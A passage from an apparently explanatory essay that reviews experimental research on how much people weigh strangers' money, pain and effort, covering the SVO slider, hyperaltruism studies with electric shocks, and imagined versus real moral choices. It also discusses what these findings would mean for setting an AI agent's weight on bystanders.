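| below −0.43 | −16.3° | −0.29 |
| −0.43 to 0 | −7.8° | −0.14 |
| 0 to 0.41 | 7.8° | 0.14 |
| 0.41 to 0.43 | 28.6° | 0.55 |
| 0.43 to 1 | 37.1° | 0.76 |
| 1 to 2.33 | 52.9° | 1.32 |
| above 2.33 | 61.4° | 1.83 |

(Exactly at a boundary the person is indifferent between all the options in one item, and their score can fall anywhere between the two neighbouring ones.)

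The tangent is therefore a convention. It doesn't recover the weight $w$ even for someone who perfectly fits $U = \pi_s + w\pi_o$, the formula it is supposed to fill in. The published example shows that a tangent may mean little. A respondent who marked the middle of every line without reading the numbers would score 22.6°, which also converts to 0.42.

The error can change what an agent does. The agent in the earlier example takes the detour round the garden only if its weight on the gardener is above 0.2. A person with $w = 0.3$ would go round, but scores only 7.8° on the slider. An engineer who copied the tangent of that angle into the agent would give it a weight of 0.14, and the agent would trample the flowers on that person's behalf.

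Converting an average angle to a weight is even less reliable than converting one person's angle. The mean angle in the Dutch panel was 28.4°, which converts to 0.54. *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures of personality traits* (Frei, Wehrli and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean of 23.9°, or 0.44, in a panel of American online workers. In both samples the scores cluster near 8° to 10° and near 35°, so the mean falls where there are fewer people. Suppose that everyone in a population is a linear chooser, and that 30% score 7.8° and 70% score 37.1°. Their mean angle is 28.3°, almost the same as the Dutch one, but their average weight could be anything from 0.30 to 0.82.

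The categories are more informative than the tangent here. A linear chooser's score jumps from the individualistic to the prosocial range at a weight of 0.41, which is also the tangent of the 22.45° boundary, so the tangent gives the right weight at that one point. If people are linear choosers, the 56% of Liu and colleagues' participants who count as prosocial all give a stranger's point at least two fifths of the weight they give their own. This is a much tighter bound than an ordinary dictator game gives.

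Many people are not linear choosers, though. The respondent with an angle of 30.6° stopped partway along the line in items 4, 5 and 6. A linear chooser stops partway only when $w$ equals the price, and the price differs across these items, so no single $w$ fits all three choices. Diminishing returns could explain such choices, but the weight then depends, as it did in the dictator game, on which points the formula covers. In the first month, the Dutch respondents kept an average of 83.8 points in item 5 and gave 66.2. If the logarithms apply to each person's final points, this implies a weight of 0.79. If they apply only to the 50 points that the respondent could move, the weight is 0.48. The tangent of that month's mean angle is 0.52.

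### Equality or the largest total

Someone who cares about equality and not about the total can also score about 37°. In the printed version of the test, a person who always picks the most equal option chooses 63/68 in item 4 and 75/75 in item 5, and scores 37.48°. A person who always picks the largest total chooses 50/100 in item 4 and has no preference in item 5, where every option adds up to 150. If they keep the 100 points there, they score 37.09°.

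Murphy and colleagues therefore wrote nine optional "secondary items". In six of them, the equal option doesn't have the largest total, and in the other three, every option has the same total. Item 7 runs from 100/50 to 70/100. Someone who wants equality chooses 81/81, while someone who wants the largest total chooses 70/100, giving up another 11 points so that the other person gets 19 more. Item 9 runs from 100/70 to 50/100. Someone who wants equality again chooses 81/81, but someone who wants the largest total chooses 100/70 and takes the bigger share.

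To summarise the answers, the researchers calculate how far a person's choices are on average from the equal options, $d_{\text{equal}}$, and how far they are from the options with the largest total, $d_{\text{total}}$. The index is

$$\frac{d_{\text{equal}}}{d_{\text{equal}} + d_{\text{total}}}$$

It is 0 for someone who always chooses equality and 1 for someone who always chooses the largest total. (The software by Crosetto and colleagues stores it as an "inequality aversion score", which is confusing, because a higher number means less aversion to inequality.)

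Among 79 people who answered prosocially throughout, 29% went for the largest total, which was the most common pattern. Murphy and colleagues put 54% closer to equality and 45% closer to the largest total. But they also report a median of 0.571, which would put more than half closer to the largest total, so the percentages and the median can't both be right. It seems safe to conclude only that both groups are large.

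An agent needs either to maximise the total or to seek equality, and the two rules can lead to opposite actions. Suppose an agent books hours in a shared workshop for its principal, and a stranger needs the workshop too. One schedule is worth 81 points to each of them, and another is worth 100 to the principal and 70 to the stranger. An agent that maximises the total picks the second schedule, and an agent that seeks equality picks the first. If the second schedule is instead worth 70 to the principal and 100 to the stranger, both agents choose as before, but the one that maximises the total now leaves its own principal worse off. The stranger is better off with the equality agent in the first case and worse off with it in the second, so neither design is always more considerate.

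An agent that maximises a total, weighted or not, needs only information about how much each person gains or loses from its action. One that aims for equality also needs information about how well off each person is to begin with, which is hard for a delivery robot to get about someone walking past.

For linear choosers, the secondary items can also narrow down the weight. In item 15 the respondent can give up 10 points so that the other person gains 50, which is 0.2 points given up per point gained. The ratio is 0.33 in item 10 and 0.6 in item 7. The people with weights of 0.5 and 0.9, who answer all six main items alike, choose differently on item 7. A researcher who wanted a number for an agent could use these switching points instead of the angle. Many researchers leave the secondary items out, and neither Liu and colleagues nor the two long-term panel studies analysed them.

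### How stable the score is

If a person's angle changed from week to week, it would be a poor basis for an agent that is supposed to act like them. The first evidence suggested that the angle is stable. When 46 students in Murphy and colleagues' study retook the test after a week, the correlation between their two scores was 0.92, and 89% stayed in the same category. The correlation for an older test, the Ring Measure, was only 0.60 in a similar group over two weeks.

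Later studies found lower correlations. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues cite a one-week correlation of 0.79 among 872 people. They also cite an Argentine study in which the correlation was 0.75 for students who received no extra money for their answers, but only 0.35 for those who played for real payoffs. The 0.35 is imprecise because the paid group had just 62 members, but it is worrying because the slider is meant to measure what people will give up, so it should work when real money is at stake.

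In their own study, de Matos Fernandes and colleagues followed 495 Dutch people for six months, testing them once a month without paying them for their choices. The correlations between months ranged from 0.66, for the first and last months, to 0.84. Among the 230 people who answered every time, the intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between people, was 0.78. About 12% of respondents changed category from one month to the next. People near the boundary at 22.45° were more likely to switch, so the researchers recommend using the angle instead of the category. This is sensible for ranking people, but it doesn't justify treating the tangent of the angle as a weight.

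Frei and colleagues ran the longest study, from 2015 to 2019. Each time, they paid participants for one randomly chosen decision, although 100 points were worth only 50 cents. They started with 1,009 people and ended with 397. They measured stability by how well people kept their rank in the group, where 1 means nobody changed rank.

| Measure | Stability after two years | Stability after four years |
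|---|---|---|
| Slider | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Dictator game | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Questionnaire on altruistic acts | 0.70 | 0.71 |

(In the prisoner's dilemma, two people decide separately whether to cooperate, and each earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does.) Slider scores were steadier than dictator game scores, but the slider averages six decisions while the dictator game records one, and averaging alone tends to make a score steadier. Scores on a ten-question personality test were steadier still, with stabilities between 0.74 and 0.84 over three and a half years.

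Dropping out did not depend on people's angles, but those who stayed became slightly more selfish, by about 0.6° a year. Frei and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the task or changes in the economy could be responsible. Women scored about 2.6° higher than men, and older people a little higher than younger ones.

The stability also varied between items. People were fairly consistent about whether to take the other person's payoff into account at all. In item 4, for example, the stability over four years was 0.55. It was only 0.24 in item 3, where the choice is between an equal split and a sacrifice for the other person, and 0.31 in item 2, where only competitors have a reason to take less than the maximum. Frei and colleagues conclude that how much people care about the other person's payoff depends more on the situation than whether they care at all. The low stability in item 2 may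 have a simpler explanation, because the Dutch respondents kept more than 99 of a possible 100 points on average. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, a few stray responses are enough to change the ranking.

Careless answers cause a different problem, because someone who clicks through the test without reading it usually looks like an ordinary person with moderate concern for others. *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* (Bakker and Dijkstra, 2021) found that the slider classes the vast majority of random responses as cooperative or individualistic, and very few as altruistic or competitive. Random marks average out to the middle of each line, so the scores spread around 22.6°, almost exactly on the border between the individualistic and prosocial categories.

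Researchers can detect such people in two ways. One is to look for contradictions, such as preferring the altruist's point to the prosocial one, the prosocial one to the individualist's, and the individualist's to the altruist's. In Murphy and colleagues' study, 2% of the students contradicted themselves in this way, compared with 10% of the people in Liu and colleagues' data. Bakker and Dijkstra proposed the other check, which uses the distance from the centre of the circle to the person's average choice. Consistent people's average choices are far from the centre, at a distance of about 43 for the two most common patterns, while marking the middle of every line gives 32.5.

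De Matos Fernandes and colleagues applied both checks, with a minimum distance of 35, and excluded 14% of the responses. When they raised the minimum to 40, the distance check alone excluded 36% and the intraclass correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.90, so the reported stability depends partly on how many responses the researchers exclude. Frei and colleagues' mean of 23.9° includes all 3,957 responses. Payment or nationality may explain some of the difference from the Dutch mean of 28.4°, but careless answers would also pull a sample's mean towards 22.6°, and so towards an apparent weight of 0.42.

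## Paying to spare others pain, and other costly help

The dictator game and the slider both measure how much people care about a stranger's money. But an agent can also hurt people physically, and a weight measured with money may not apply to pain. In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2014), people chose between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer. Most participants gave up more money to spare a stranger a shock than to spare themselves one, which corresponds to a caring weight above 1.

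### Trading money against shocks

Oxford University's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others* describes an experiment with 80 pairs of adults. The researchers randomly made one person in each pair the decider and the other the receiver, and told neither who their partner was. They matched the shocks to each person's pain threshold, so that they would be mildly painful but tolerable, and told the deciders that the receivers' shocks were matched the same way. One shock was therefore meant to be about equally unpleasant for both people.

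Each decider sat alone at a computer and made 150 to 160 choices, such as whether to take 7 shocks with £10 or 10 shocks with £15. The shocks were for the decider in half the choices and for the receiver in the other half, but the decider always got the money. Some choices offered money for adding shocks, and others let the decider pay to remove some. At the end, the researchers carried out one of the choices. The deciders knew that their decisions would stay secret.

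Someone who prefers 10 shocks with £15 accepts three more shocks for another £5, so they value avoiding a shock at no more than £1.67. By offering many different rates, the researchers could estimate the price that each decider put on a shock. Their model is

$$V = (1 - \kappa)\,\Delta m - \kappa\,\Delta s$$

where $\Delta m$ is the extra money in the more painful option, $\Delta s$ is the number of extra shocks and $\kappa$ is the harm aversion parameter, which lies between 0 and 1. The higher $V$ is, the more likely the decider is to take the more painful option. A decider with $\kappa = 0$ accepts any number of shocks for a little more money, while one with $\kappa$ close to 1 gives up a great deal to avoid a single shock.

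At $V = 0$ the decider is indifferent between the options. Rearranging gives the price of one shock:

$$\frac{\Delta m}{\Delta s} = \frac{\kappa}{1 - \kappa}$$

The researchers estimate one $\kappa$ for shocks to the decider, $\kappa_s$, and another for shocks to the stranger, $\kappa_o$. The caring weight for pain is the price of a stranger's shock divided by the price of one's own:

$$w = \frac{\kappa_o/(1 - \kappa_o)}{\kappa_s/(1 - \kappa_s)}$$

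Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.3 for oneself and 0.4 for the stranger, with money counted in pounds. The prices are then 43p and 67p, and $w$ is about 1.6.

The comparison here should use the prices rather than $\kappa$, because $\kappa$ depends on the unit of money. Prices of 20p and 40p give $\kappa$s of 0.17 and 0.29 in pounds, but 0.95 and 0.98 in pence. The ratio of the prices is 2 either way. Researchers usually report the difference $\kappa_o - \kappa_s$, which is a good test of whether people treat the stranger's pain differently from their own, but it isn't a weight a designer could copy.

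### How much more people pay for a stranger

On average, the deciders gave up 20p for each shock removed from themselves and 40p for each one removed from the stranger. They wanted 30p for each extra shock they received and 50p for each extra one the stranger received. They therefore gave the stranger's shocks twice the weight of their own when removing shocks, and about 1.7 times the weight when adding them. Researchers call it hyperaltruism when people give another person's harm more weight than their own.

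The same deciders could donate part of their winnings to charity at the end, and they gave 20% on average. Under the logarithmic formula for the dictator game, that implies a weight of 0.25, an eighth of the weight they gave a stranger's pain when they paid to remove shocks. The exact ratio isn't reliable, because the formula is fragile and giving to a charity differs from helping a stranger in the next room. But the conversion alone can't explain such a large gap, because people who give 20% of their money to others clearly aren't putting others' money ahead of their own.

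A weight of 2 may also be too high. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, repeated the task with people who had taken either a drug or a placebo. Hyperaltruism appeared again in both placebo groups, but it was weaker. The table compares the prices from the two papers. (The 2015 prices combine choices that added shocks with choices that removed them.)

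| Participants and choice | Price of own shock | Price of stranger's shock | $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, paying to remove shocks | 20p | 40p | 2.0 |
| 2014, accepting money to add shocks | 30p | 50p | 1.7 |
| 2015, placebo | 35p | 44p | 1.3 |
| 2015, citalopram | 60p | 73p | 1.2 |

Citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin levels between nerve cells, nearly doubled both prices but hardly changed their ratio. The drug made people care more about pain in general without making them care more about the stranger relative to themselves. Similarly, Oxford University reports that people with more psychopathic traits were more willing to shock others in the 2014 experiment, but also more willing to shock themselves. Someone who accepts little money to hurt a stranger may therefore still have an ordinary caring weight. A second drug, levodopa, which raises dopamine levels, did affect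 how people weighed the stranger's pain against their own. Those who took it no longer showed significantly more aversion to the stranger's shocks than to their own.

### More concern for the pain, or less for the money

The price ratio equals the caring weight only if a pound earned by hurting a stranger is worth as much to the decider as any other pound. It might be worth less, because the decider feels guilty about it. Suppose that such money is worth only a fraction $q$ of its normal value, and that the decider would pay $c$ to avoid a shock of their own. They then shock the stranger for money if

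$$q\,\Delta m > w\,c\,\Delta s$$

so the price of a stranger's shock is $wc/q$ and the ratio of the two prices is $w/q$. A ratio of 2 can mean that the stranger's pain counts double ($w = 2$, $q = 1$). It can equally mean that the stranger's pain counts the same as the decider's own and the money counts half ($w = 1$, $q = 0.5$). Choices in this task alone can't distinguish the two.

*Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (Yu, Siegel and Crockett, 2018) uses brain scans to argue for the second explanation. If hyperaltruistic people care more about others' pain, their brain areas that respond to pain should react relatively more strongly to the stranger's shocks. Crockett and her colleagues found no area that did. But the more hyperaltruistic a person was, the less their dorsal striatum, which responds to rewards, reacted to money earned by shocking the stranger compared with money earned by shocking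 themselves. This is suggestive, but it is a correlation between brain activity and choices, and the scans could have missed a difference in how people represent pain.

A more direct way to find $w$ is to remove money from the choice. In *Social redistribution of pain and money*, Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2015) gave 47 participants starting allocations of 24 shocks between themselves and an anonymous recipient. Participants could leave each allocation alone or change it by moving a fixed number of shocks. Fifteen participants kept more than half of the shocks on average across their choices, while the group as a whole divided them almost exactly equally.

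Story and colleagues explain these choices with a weighted sum of the two people's outcomes in which each further shock to the same person hurts more than the last. A person with $w = 1$ then prefers an equal split, and a person with $w$ above 1 takes more than half of the shocks. The average fitted weight for pain was 1.17 (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.44). (They also call this weight $\kappa$, but it corresponds to $w$ here, not to the harm aversion parameter.) Among the 25 participants who also divided money, the average weight on the other person's money was 0.81 (interval 0.64 to 0.96).

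If $w$ is 1.17, a price ratio of 2 implies that money earned by shocking a stranger is worth about 60% of its normal value. The 2015 placebo group's ratio of 1.3 implies about 90%, a much smaller discount for guilt to explain. This comparison is only rough because the participants and procedures differed. On average, people seem to give a stranger's pain about as much weight as their own, though this varies substantially between people. The evidence for an average weight well above 1 seems to depend on choices in which people would profit from the stranger's pain.

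Another possible explanation for the higher price is that deciders don't know how bad a shock is for somebody else. Crockett and colleagues suggested in 2015 that people may err on the side of caution to avoid causing a stranger intolerable pain. Suppose someone would pay 20p to avoid a shock, and thinks the same shock is equally likely to be just as bad for the stranger or three times as bad. On average, the stranger's shock is then worth 40p to avoid, so even a person with $w = 1$ pays twice as much for the stranger. This explanation would also fit the finding in both papers that the most hyperaltruistic people slowed down the most when deciding for the stranger.

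A designer should therefore be careful about copying the ratio of 2. The full formula of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues already averages over several guesses about what each person wants, so an agent using it would become more cautious when some guesses were much worse than others. A caring weight of 2 would count the same uncertainty again.

### Taking a shock so that a stranger can earn money

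In all of these choices, the decider could give up money to spare the stranger pain, or take the stranger's pain themselves. In *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017) also asked people to accept pain so that a stranger could earn money. They gave 63 participants, with an average age of about 20, the same 100 offers in each of four conditions. Each offer combined a reward of up to $2 with a shock of varying intensity, and participants could accept or reject it. The researchers carried out some of the accepted offers, with the next participant as the other person.

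| Who gets the money | Who gets the shock | Offers accepted | What influenced choices more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | Most | Money |
| Participant | Stranger | Fewer | Both about equally |
| Stranger | Stranger | Fewer | Both about equally |
| Stranger | Participant | Fewest | Shock |

Participants were less willing to profit from shocking a stranger than from shocking themselves, which confirms hyperaltruism. But they were even less willing to take a shock so that the stranger could have the money. They gave the stranger's pain a higher caring weight than their own, but gave the stranger's money a lower one. How much money a participant gave up to spare the stranger pain was also unrelated to how much pain they accepted to earn the stranger money.

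Even two weights, one for pain and one for money, don't fit the results. Suppose a participant weights a stranger's pain at 1.2 times their own and a stranger's money at 0.8 times their own (figures chosen for illustration). If $1 is just enough for them to accept a certain shock for their own profit, they should require $1.20 when the stranger gets the shock and they get the money, $1.25 when they get the shock and the stranger gets the money, and $1.50 when the stranger gets both. They should therefore reject the most offers in that last case, but the actual participants rejected more when they took the shock and the stranger got the money. People seem to weight a stranger's money differently depending on who has to suffer for it.

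Participants accepted fewer offers when the stranger got both the money and the shock than when they got both themselves. Caution about what the stranger can tolerate could explain this difference, but reluctance to profit from someone else's pain can't, because participants earned nothing when the stranger got the money.

### Losing money instead of gaining it

Hyperaltruism also depends on whether people stand to gain or lose money. Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, had 80 people make 240 choices each. In half the choices, as in the original task, the more painful option paid more, and in the other half it meant losing less. For example, one choice might be between losing £10 with 7 shocks and losing £5 with 10 shocks. The second option adds three shocks and leaves the person £5 better off, so $\Delta m$, $\Delta s$ and the predicted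 choice are the same as in the earlier example.

With gains, participants chose the less painful option more often for the stranger than for themselves. With losses, the difference disappeared. The same thing happened in a second group of 46 people when they took a placebo.

Zhang and colleagues found that switching from gains to losses changed how people responded to the shocks. With gains, people responded more strongly to the number of shocks for the stranger than to the number for themselves, and with losses they responded about equally to both. The difference in how they responded to the money didn't change significantly. Loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing a sum more than one enjoys gaining it, doesn't easily explain this result, because it makes money matter more in choices about one's own shocks as well as the stranger's and so should raise or lower both prices together. The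 result is evidence that concern for the pain itself plays some part in hyperaltruism, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that only the value of the money matters.

Zhang and colleagues think people see the two situations differently. When participants in the second group could only lose money, they were less likely to describe their choices as harming the other person. After a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin, they were more likely to see those choices as harmful, and hyperaltruism returned.

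This makes it hard to take a single weight from the task, even for pain. If an agent saves a company £5 by exposing someone to a risk, the company can describe the £5 as extra profit or as an avoided cost, and human choices suggest a higher weight on the person's pain under the first description. A designer who wants the agent to treat the two descriptions alike has to choose one of the weights or something in between.

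### Helping that takes effort

Many ordinary kinds of help, such as carrying someone's bags, take effort rather than money. People try to avoid effort. *Cognitive effort for self, strangers, and charities* reports that people in laboratory experiments will even endure physical pain to avoid thinking hard. In *Prosocial apathy for helping others when effort is required*, Lockwood and colleagues (2017) gave people a choice between resting for a small reward and squeezing a handle for a larger one. The reward went to the participant in some rounds and to somebody else in others.

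They describe the value of a reward $R$ that requires effort $E$ as

$$V = R - kE^2$$

where $k$ measures how quickly effort makes the reward less attractive. Squaring the effort means that going from moderate to hard work costs more than going from light to moderate work. The researchers estimate one $k$ for working for oneself, $k_s$, and another for working for someone else, $k_o$.

We can get a caring weight from these as well. The effort is equally tiring whoever gets the reward, so a person who values the other's reward at $w$ times their own should work if $wR$ exceeds $k_sE^2$, or equivalently if $R$ exceeds $(k_s/w)E^2$. This means that $k_o = k_s/w$, and therefore

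$$w = \frac{k_s}{k_o}$$

Suppose a person has a $k$ of 0.2 when working for themselves and 0.4 when working for a stranger, which gives a weight of 0.5. At an effort level of 5, they would work for any reward above 5 points for themselves, but only for a reward above 10 points for the stranger.

Lockwood and colleagues found that people were less willing to work for someone else's reward than for their own, especially when the work was hard, so the weight on the other person's reward is below 1. When participants agreed to help, they also squeezed less hard than they did for themselves. *Distinct neural representations for prosocial and self-benefiting effort* reports a similar drop in force, but participants still squeezed hard enough to earn the reward in 97% of rounds, whoever it was for. Because the weaker squeeze rarely lost the other person the reward, the refusals to work at all are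 better evidence of how much participants cared.

People seem to work harder to spare a stranger pain than to earn them money. In *Avoiding Pain to Others Motivates Effortful Prosocial Behavior*, participants could squeeze a handle to reduce either their own shocks or another person's. They used about the same force for both, averaging 0.48 for themselves and 0.49 for the other person on the paper's scale. This doesn't prove that $w$ is exactly 1, because the study measured how hard people squeezed, not which rewards they turned down. But it contrasts clearly with the weaker squeezes for another person's money.

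*Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* found the same contrast when it compared both kinds of choice in one group of online participants. They chose the option with fewer shocks in 46% of rounds when the shocks were for a stranger and in 37% when the shocks were for themselves, yet they were less willing to work for another person's reward than for their own. The shocks were imaginary, which may matter because people can behave differently when the pain is real. The Pain versus Gain experiment in *What we say and what we do* tested this possibility directly.

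### How concern falls with social distance

The other person in these experiments is nearly always a stranger. *Influence of Self-Relevance and Reputational Concerns on Altruistic Moral Decision Making* notes that people give up more for their family and friends. In *Social Discounting*, Jones and Rachlin (2006) measured how quickly generosity declines with social distance. They asked people to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, from their dearest friend or relative to an acquaintance. For several places on the list, participants chose between a hypothetical amount of money for themselves and a hypothetical $75 for the person in that place.

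The amount that participants would give up fell along a curve of the form

$$v = \frac{V}{1 + kN}$$

where $N$ is the person's place on the list, $v$ is the amount given up for them, $V$ is the amount one would give up at a distance of zero and $k$ is how steeply concern declines. (This $V$ and $k$ are not the ones in the earlier formulas.) For a linear chooser, the caring weight is the largest amount they would give up divided by the amount the other person receives. If $V$ is equal to the $75 on offer, the weight is

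$$w(N) = \frac{1}{1 + kN}$$

With a $k$ of 0.05, chosen for illustration, the weight is 0.95 for the closest person, 0.67 for the tenth, 0.50 for the twentieth, 0.29 for the fiftieth and 0.17 for the hundredth. The weight falls fastest among the people one knows best, dropping by 0.45 from the first person to the twentieth but by only 0.12 from the fiftieth to the hundredth.

If a designer copied this curve into a personal assistant, the assistant would take great care of its principal's sister and very little of a passer-by. Most bystanders are people the principal has never met, so they would fall beyond the end of the list. A designer could also reasonably leave out the curve, since a person's reasons for favouring their sister don't obviously apply to a machine.

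### Not harming and giving

The money-and-shocks task differs from the dictator game in two ways: people can cause harm rather than provide a benefit, and the stakes for the other person are physical pain rather than money. Comparing the two therefore can't show whether the high weights on pain and low weights on money arise mainly because people are more reluctant to harm others than eager to help them, or mainly because they care about pain.

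Other results partly separate the effect of pain versus money from the effect of harming versus helping. List's dictators readily took money from strangers when the rules allowed it, even though this left the strangers worse off. Crockett and colleagues' deciders paid twice as much to remove a stranger's shocks as to remove their own, even though removing shocks is a form of help. Participants also squeezed a handle as hard to relieve a stranger's pain as to relieve their own. These results suggest that whether pain or money is at stake matters at least as much as whether the act harms or helps.

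Harming someone still seems to matter separately from how much pain they feel. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the shocks were equally painful with gains and with losses, but people were hyperaltruistic only when they tended to see their choice as hurting someone. People can also be reluctant to harm others financially. In *Cruel to be kind but not cruel for cash*, Perera, Canic and Ludvig told participants they could take money from an orphan, and found them more willing to take it for a charity than for themselves.

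An agent with a single caring weight can't reproduce this behaviour. Its designer could instead use one weight for making people worse off and another for making them better off. Suppose the weight is 1.3 for harms, as in the 2015 placebo group, and 0.4 for benefits, as the logarithmic formula gives for an average dictator. The agent would then spend 10 points of its principal's time to prevent a harm of more than about 8 points to a bystander, but would spend the same time to provide a benefit only if it was worth more than 25 points. The version of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' formula that penalises harm without rewarding help gives benefits a weight of zero.

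A designer who uses two weights also has to specify what counts as being worse off. When a bystander is already in pain that the agent could stop, the agent gives that pain a weight of 0.4 if it compares the outcome with the bystander's present condition, and 1.3 if it compares the outcome with the bystander's condition without the pain.

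## What people say, what they do in the laboratory and what they do outside it

Experiments with real shocks and real money are expensive, so researchers often ask people to imagine the choice. Jones and Rachlin's participants, for example, gave up only hypothetical money for the people on their lists. If imagined choices matched real ones, a designer could find a caring weight with a questionnaire. But if laboratory choices did not match behaviour elsewhere, even a carefully measured weight would describe only what volunteers do in experiments.

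### Imagined and real shocks

*What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall et al., 2012) compares imagined and real choices in the Pain versus Gain experiment. Participants who made real choices, called deciders, each received £20 and went through 20 rounds. In each round they could spend up to £1 to weaken an electric shock to another person, the receiver. Paying the full £1 cancelled the shock, and paying nothing left it at its strongest. At the end, a random draw multiplied the remaining money by between 1 and 10, so a decider who spent nothing could take home up to £200.

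The deciders met the receiver, felt a mild sample shock themselves, and watched on video as the receiver's hand reacted to each shock. The receiver was actually working with the researchers, and the videos had been recorded earlier. Another group only read a short description of the situation and said whether they would keep their £20 or spend it to stop the shocks.

The 26 people who imagined the choice said they would keep £1.53 on average, and only 7% would keep anything. The 20 people who made the choice for real kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% predicted the opposite, that participants would keep less money when the stakes were real.

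The samples were small, but the gap is too large to be chance. Its true size could plausibly be anywhere from about £8 to £14. Doubt that the shocks were real doesn't seem to explain the gap. FeldmanHall and colleagues excluded four people who had such doubts, and the 15 deciders who were most convinced still kept £11.75.

A bigger problem is that the two groups answered different questions. The people deciding for real made 20 choices and could pay any part of £1 each time, while the written version asked a single all-or-nothing question. The published average and spread match what we would get if 2 of the 26 people said they would keep all £20 and the other 24 said they would keep none of it. Someone who would have kept £8 and spent £12 could not say so, and may have said they would keep nothing.

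In a second study, the researchers tested three more detailed imaginary versions on 96 new people. (The paper gives the total as 93, but its groups add up to 96.) Sixty-three people read a longer description, and 18 went through all 20 rounds on a computer. The other 15 did nearly everything the real deciders had done, including meeting the receiver and feeling the sample shock, but knew that the money and the remaining shocks were imaginary. The more detailed the version, the more money people kept, and the last group kept about as much as the real deciders.

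Imaginary stakes alone therefore don't seem to make people overstate their kindness, although with only 15 and 20 people in the two groups, the comparison could have missed a difference of about £3. FeldmanHall and colleagues suggest that people who read a bare description have to imagine the situation, and that the rule against hurting others then influences them more than money they can't see. The switch from one question to 20 choices may also have contributed.

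The experiment does not yield a caring weight, because the deciders, unlike participants in the money-and-shocks task, never chose how much to spend on protecting themselves. They spent about 37p per round to protect the receiver, but they might have kept just as much money if the shocks had been their own, so the result doesn't contradict hyperaltruism.

### Smaller gaps, and one in the other direction

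When little money is at stake, imagined and real choices can be much closer. *Paying £1 or nothing in dictator games* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat, 2024) had 1,195 people decide online how to split £1 with another participant. It randomly assigned them to certain payment, a one in ten chance of payment, or a hypothetical choice. Average giving did not differ significantly between the groups, but the hypothetical gifts varied less. A designer who relied on the hypothetical answers would get the average about right but underestimate how much people differ.

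This doesn't show that people can accurately imagine what they would do with £200, because keeping a pound isn't very tempting. In some earlier dictator experiments, including the 1994 study by Forsythe and colleagues, people were more generous with imaginary money than with real money, while in others there was no difference.

Researchers have also compared real and imagined choices in versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems* (Gold, Colman and Pulford, 2014) replaced the deaths with lost meals. The researchers set aside money to buy one meal each for several children in a Ugandan orphanage. Participants then watched a ball roll across a screen towards photos of five of the children, who would lose their meals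 if the ball hit the photos. Participants could click a switch within 11 seconds to send the ball towards a single child's photo instead. The researchers really did withdraw the lost meals before sending their donation.

| Participants | Clicked the switch in the real version | Said they would click it |
|---|---|---|
| British | 80% of 45 | 91% of 55 |
| Chinese | 49% of 61 | 73% of 45 |

As in the Pain versus Gain experiment, more people said they would take the helpful action than actually took it, but the gap was much smaller. The British difference of 11 percentage points could easily be chance in groups of this size. The Chinese difference is harder to attribute to chance, but the real version was in English and the imagined one in Chinese, so some people may have understood the imagined one better. Gold and colleagues also point out that in the real version anyone who took longer than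 11 seconds counted as refusing, whereas the imagined one had no time limit.

The gap can also go the other way. *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment by Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets in which 192 students had 20 seconds to decide whether to divert a painful shock from a cage of five mice to a cage with one. (The machine did not actually shock any mice.) Another 83 people only imagined the choice, and they were twice as likely to do nothing. The students had answered written moral dilemmas a week or two earlier, and their answers didn't predict what they did in the laboratory.

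The participants in both experiments had nothing to gain or lose, so their choices show whether people will harm one individual to spare five, but not how much they value others relative to themselves. The experiments do show that we can't correct imagined choices by subtracting a fixed amount of exaggerated kindness. People exaggerated most when they answered a short question about giving up a large sum, which is also the easiest kind of question to put in a survey.

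### Predictions, perceived norms and moral judgements

The term "stated norm" covers three things. A prediction is what someone expects they or others would do. A perceived norm is what someone thinks others approve of. A moral judgement is what someone thinks is right.

Even one person's moral judgment can differ from their prediction of what they would do. In the imagined version of the choice about the orphans' meals, 50 of the 55 British participants said they would click the switch, while 17 said that clicking it would be morally wrong. So at least 12 people, or 22%, predicted that they would do something they considered wrong. A designer who wanted an agent to follow these people's stated norm would have to choose between the two answers.

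People's moral judgements may also differ between situations in which they would act the same way. Many people think it acceptable to harm one person to save five by some means but not by others. *Do as I say, don't do as I do* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2015) found that such differences in judgement did not lead to different decisions when the consequences were real.

*Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (Contreras-Huerta, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares people's judgements of others with their own behaviour, using data from 61 people who had done the money-and-shocks task. At least a week later, they rated how blameworthy it was to accept more shocks for a stranger in return for more money. Without knowing it, they were rating the choices they had faced themselves. The researchers multiplied each blame rating by the participant's estimated probability of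 making that choice, and added up the results.

By this measure, 97% of the participants were hypocritical to some degree. Assigning a little blame to a choice that they had a small chance of making was enough to score above zero, so the differences between people are more informative. People with higher scores, who blamed others more for things they would do themselves, were less willing to squeeze a handle to earn money for a stranger, but about as willing as everyone else to do it for themselves. The harshness of someone's judgements is therefore a poor guide to how much they will help.

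### Measuring a perceived norm

If researchers simply ask what other people approve of, participants have no particular reason to answer carefully or honestly. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), Krupka and Weber gave them a reason by paying them to match each other's answers.

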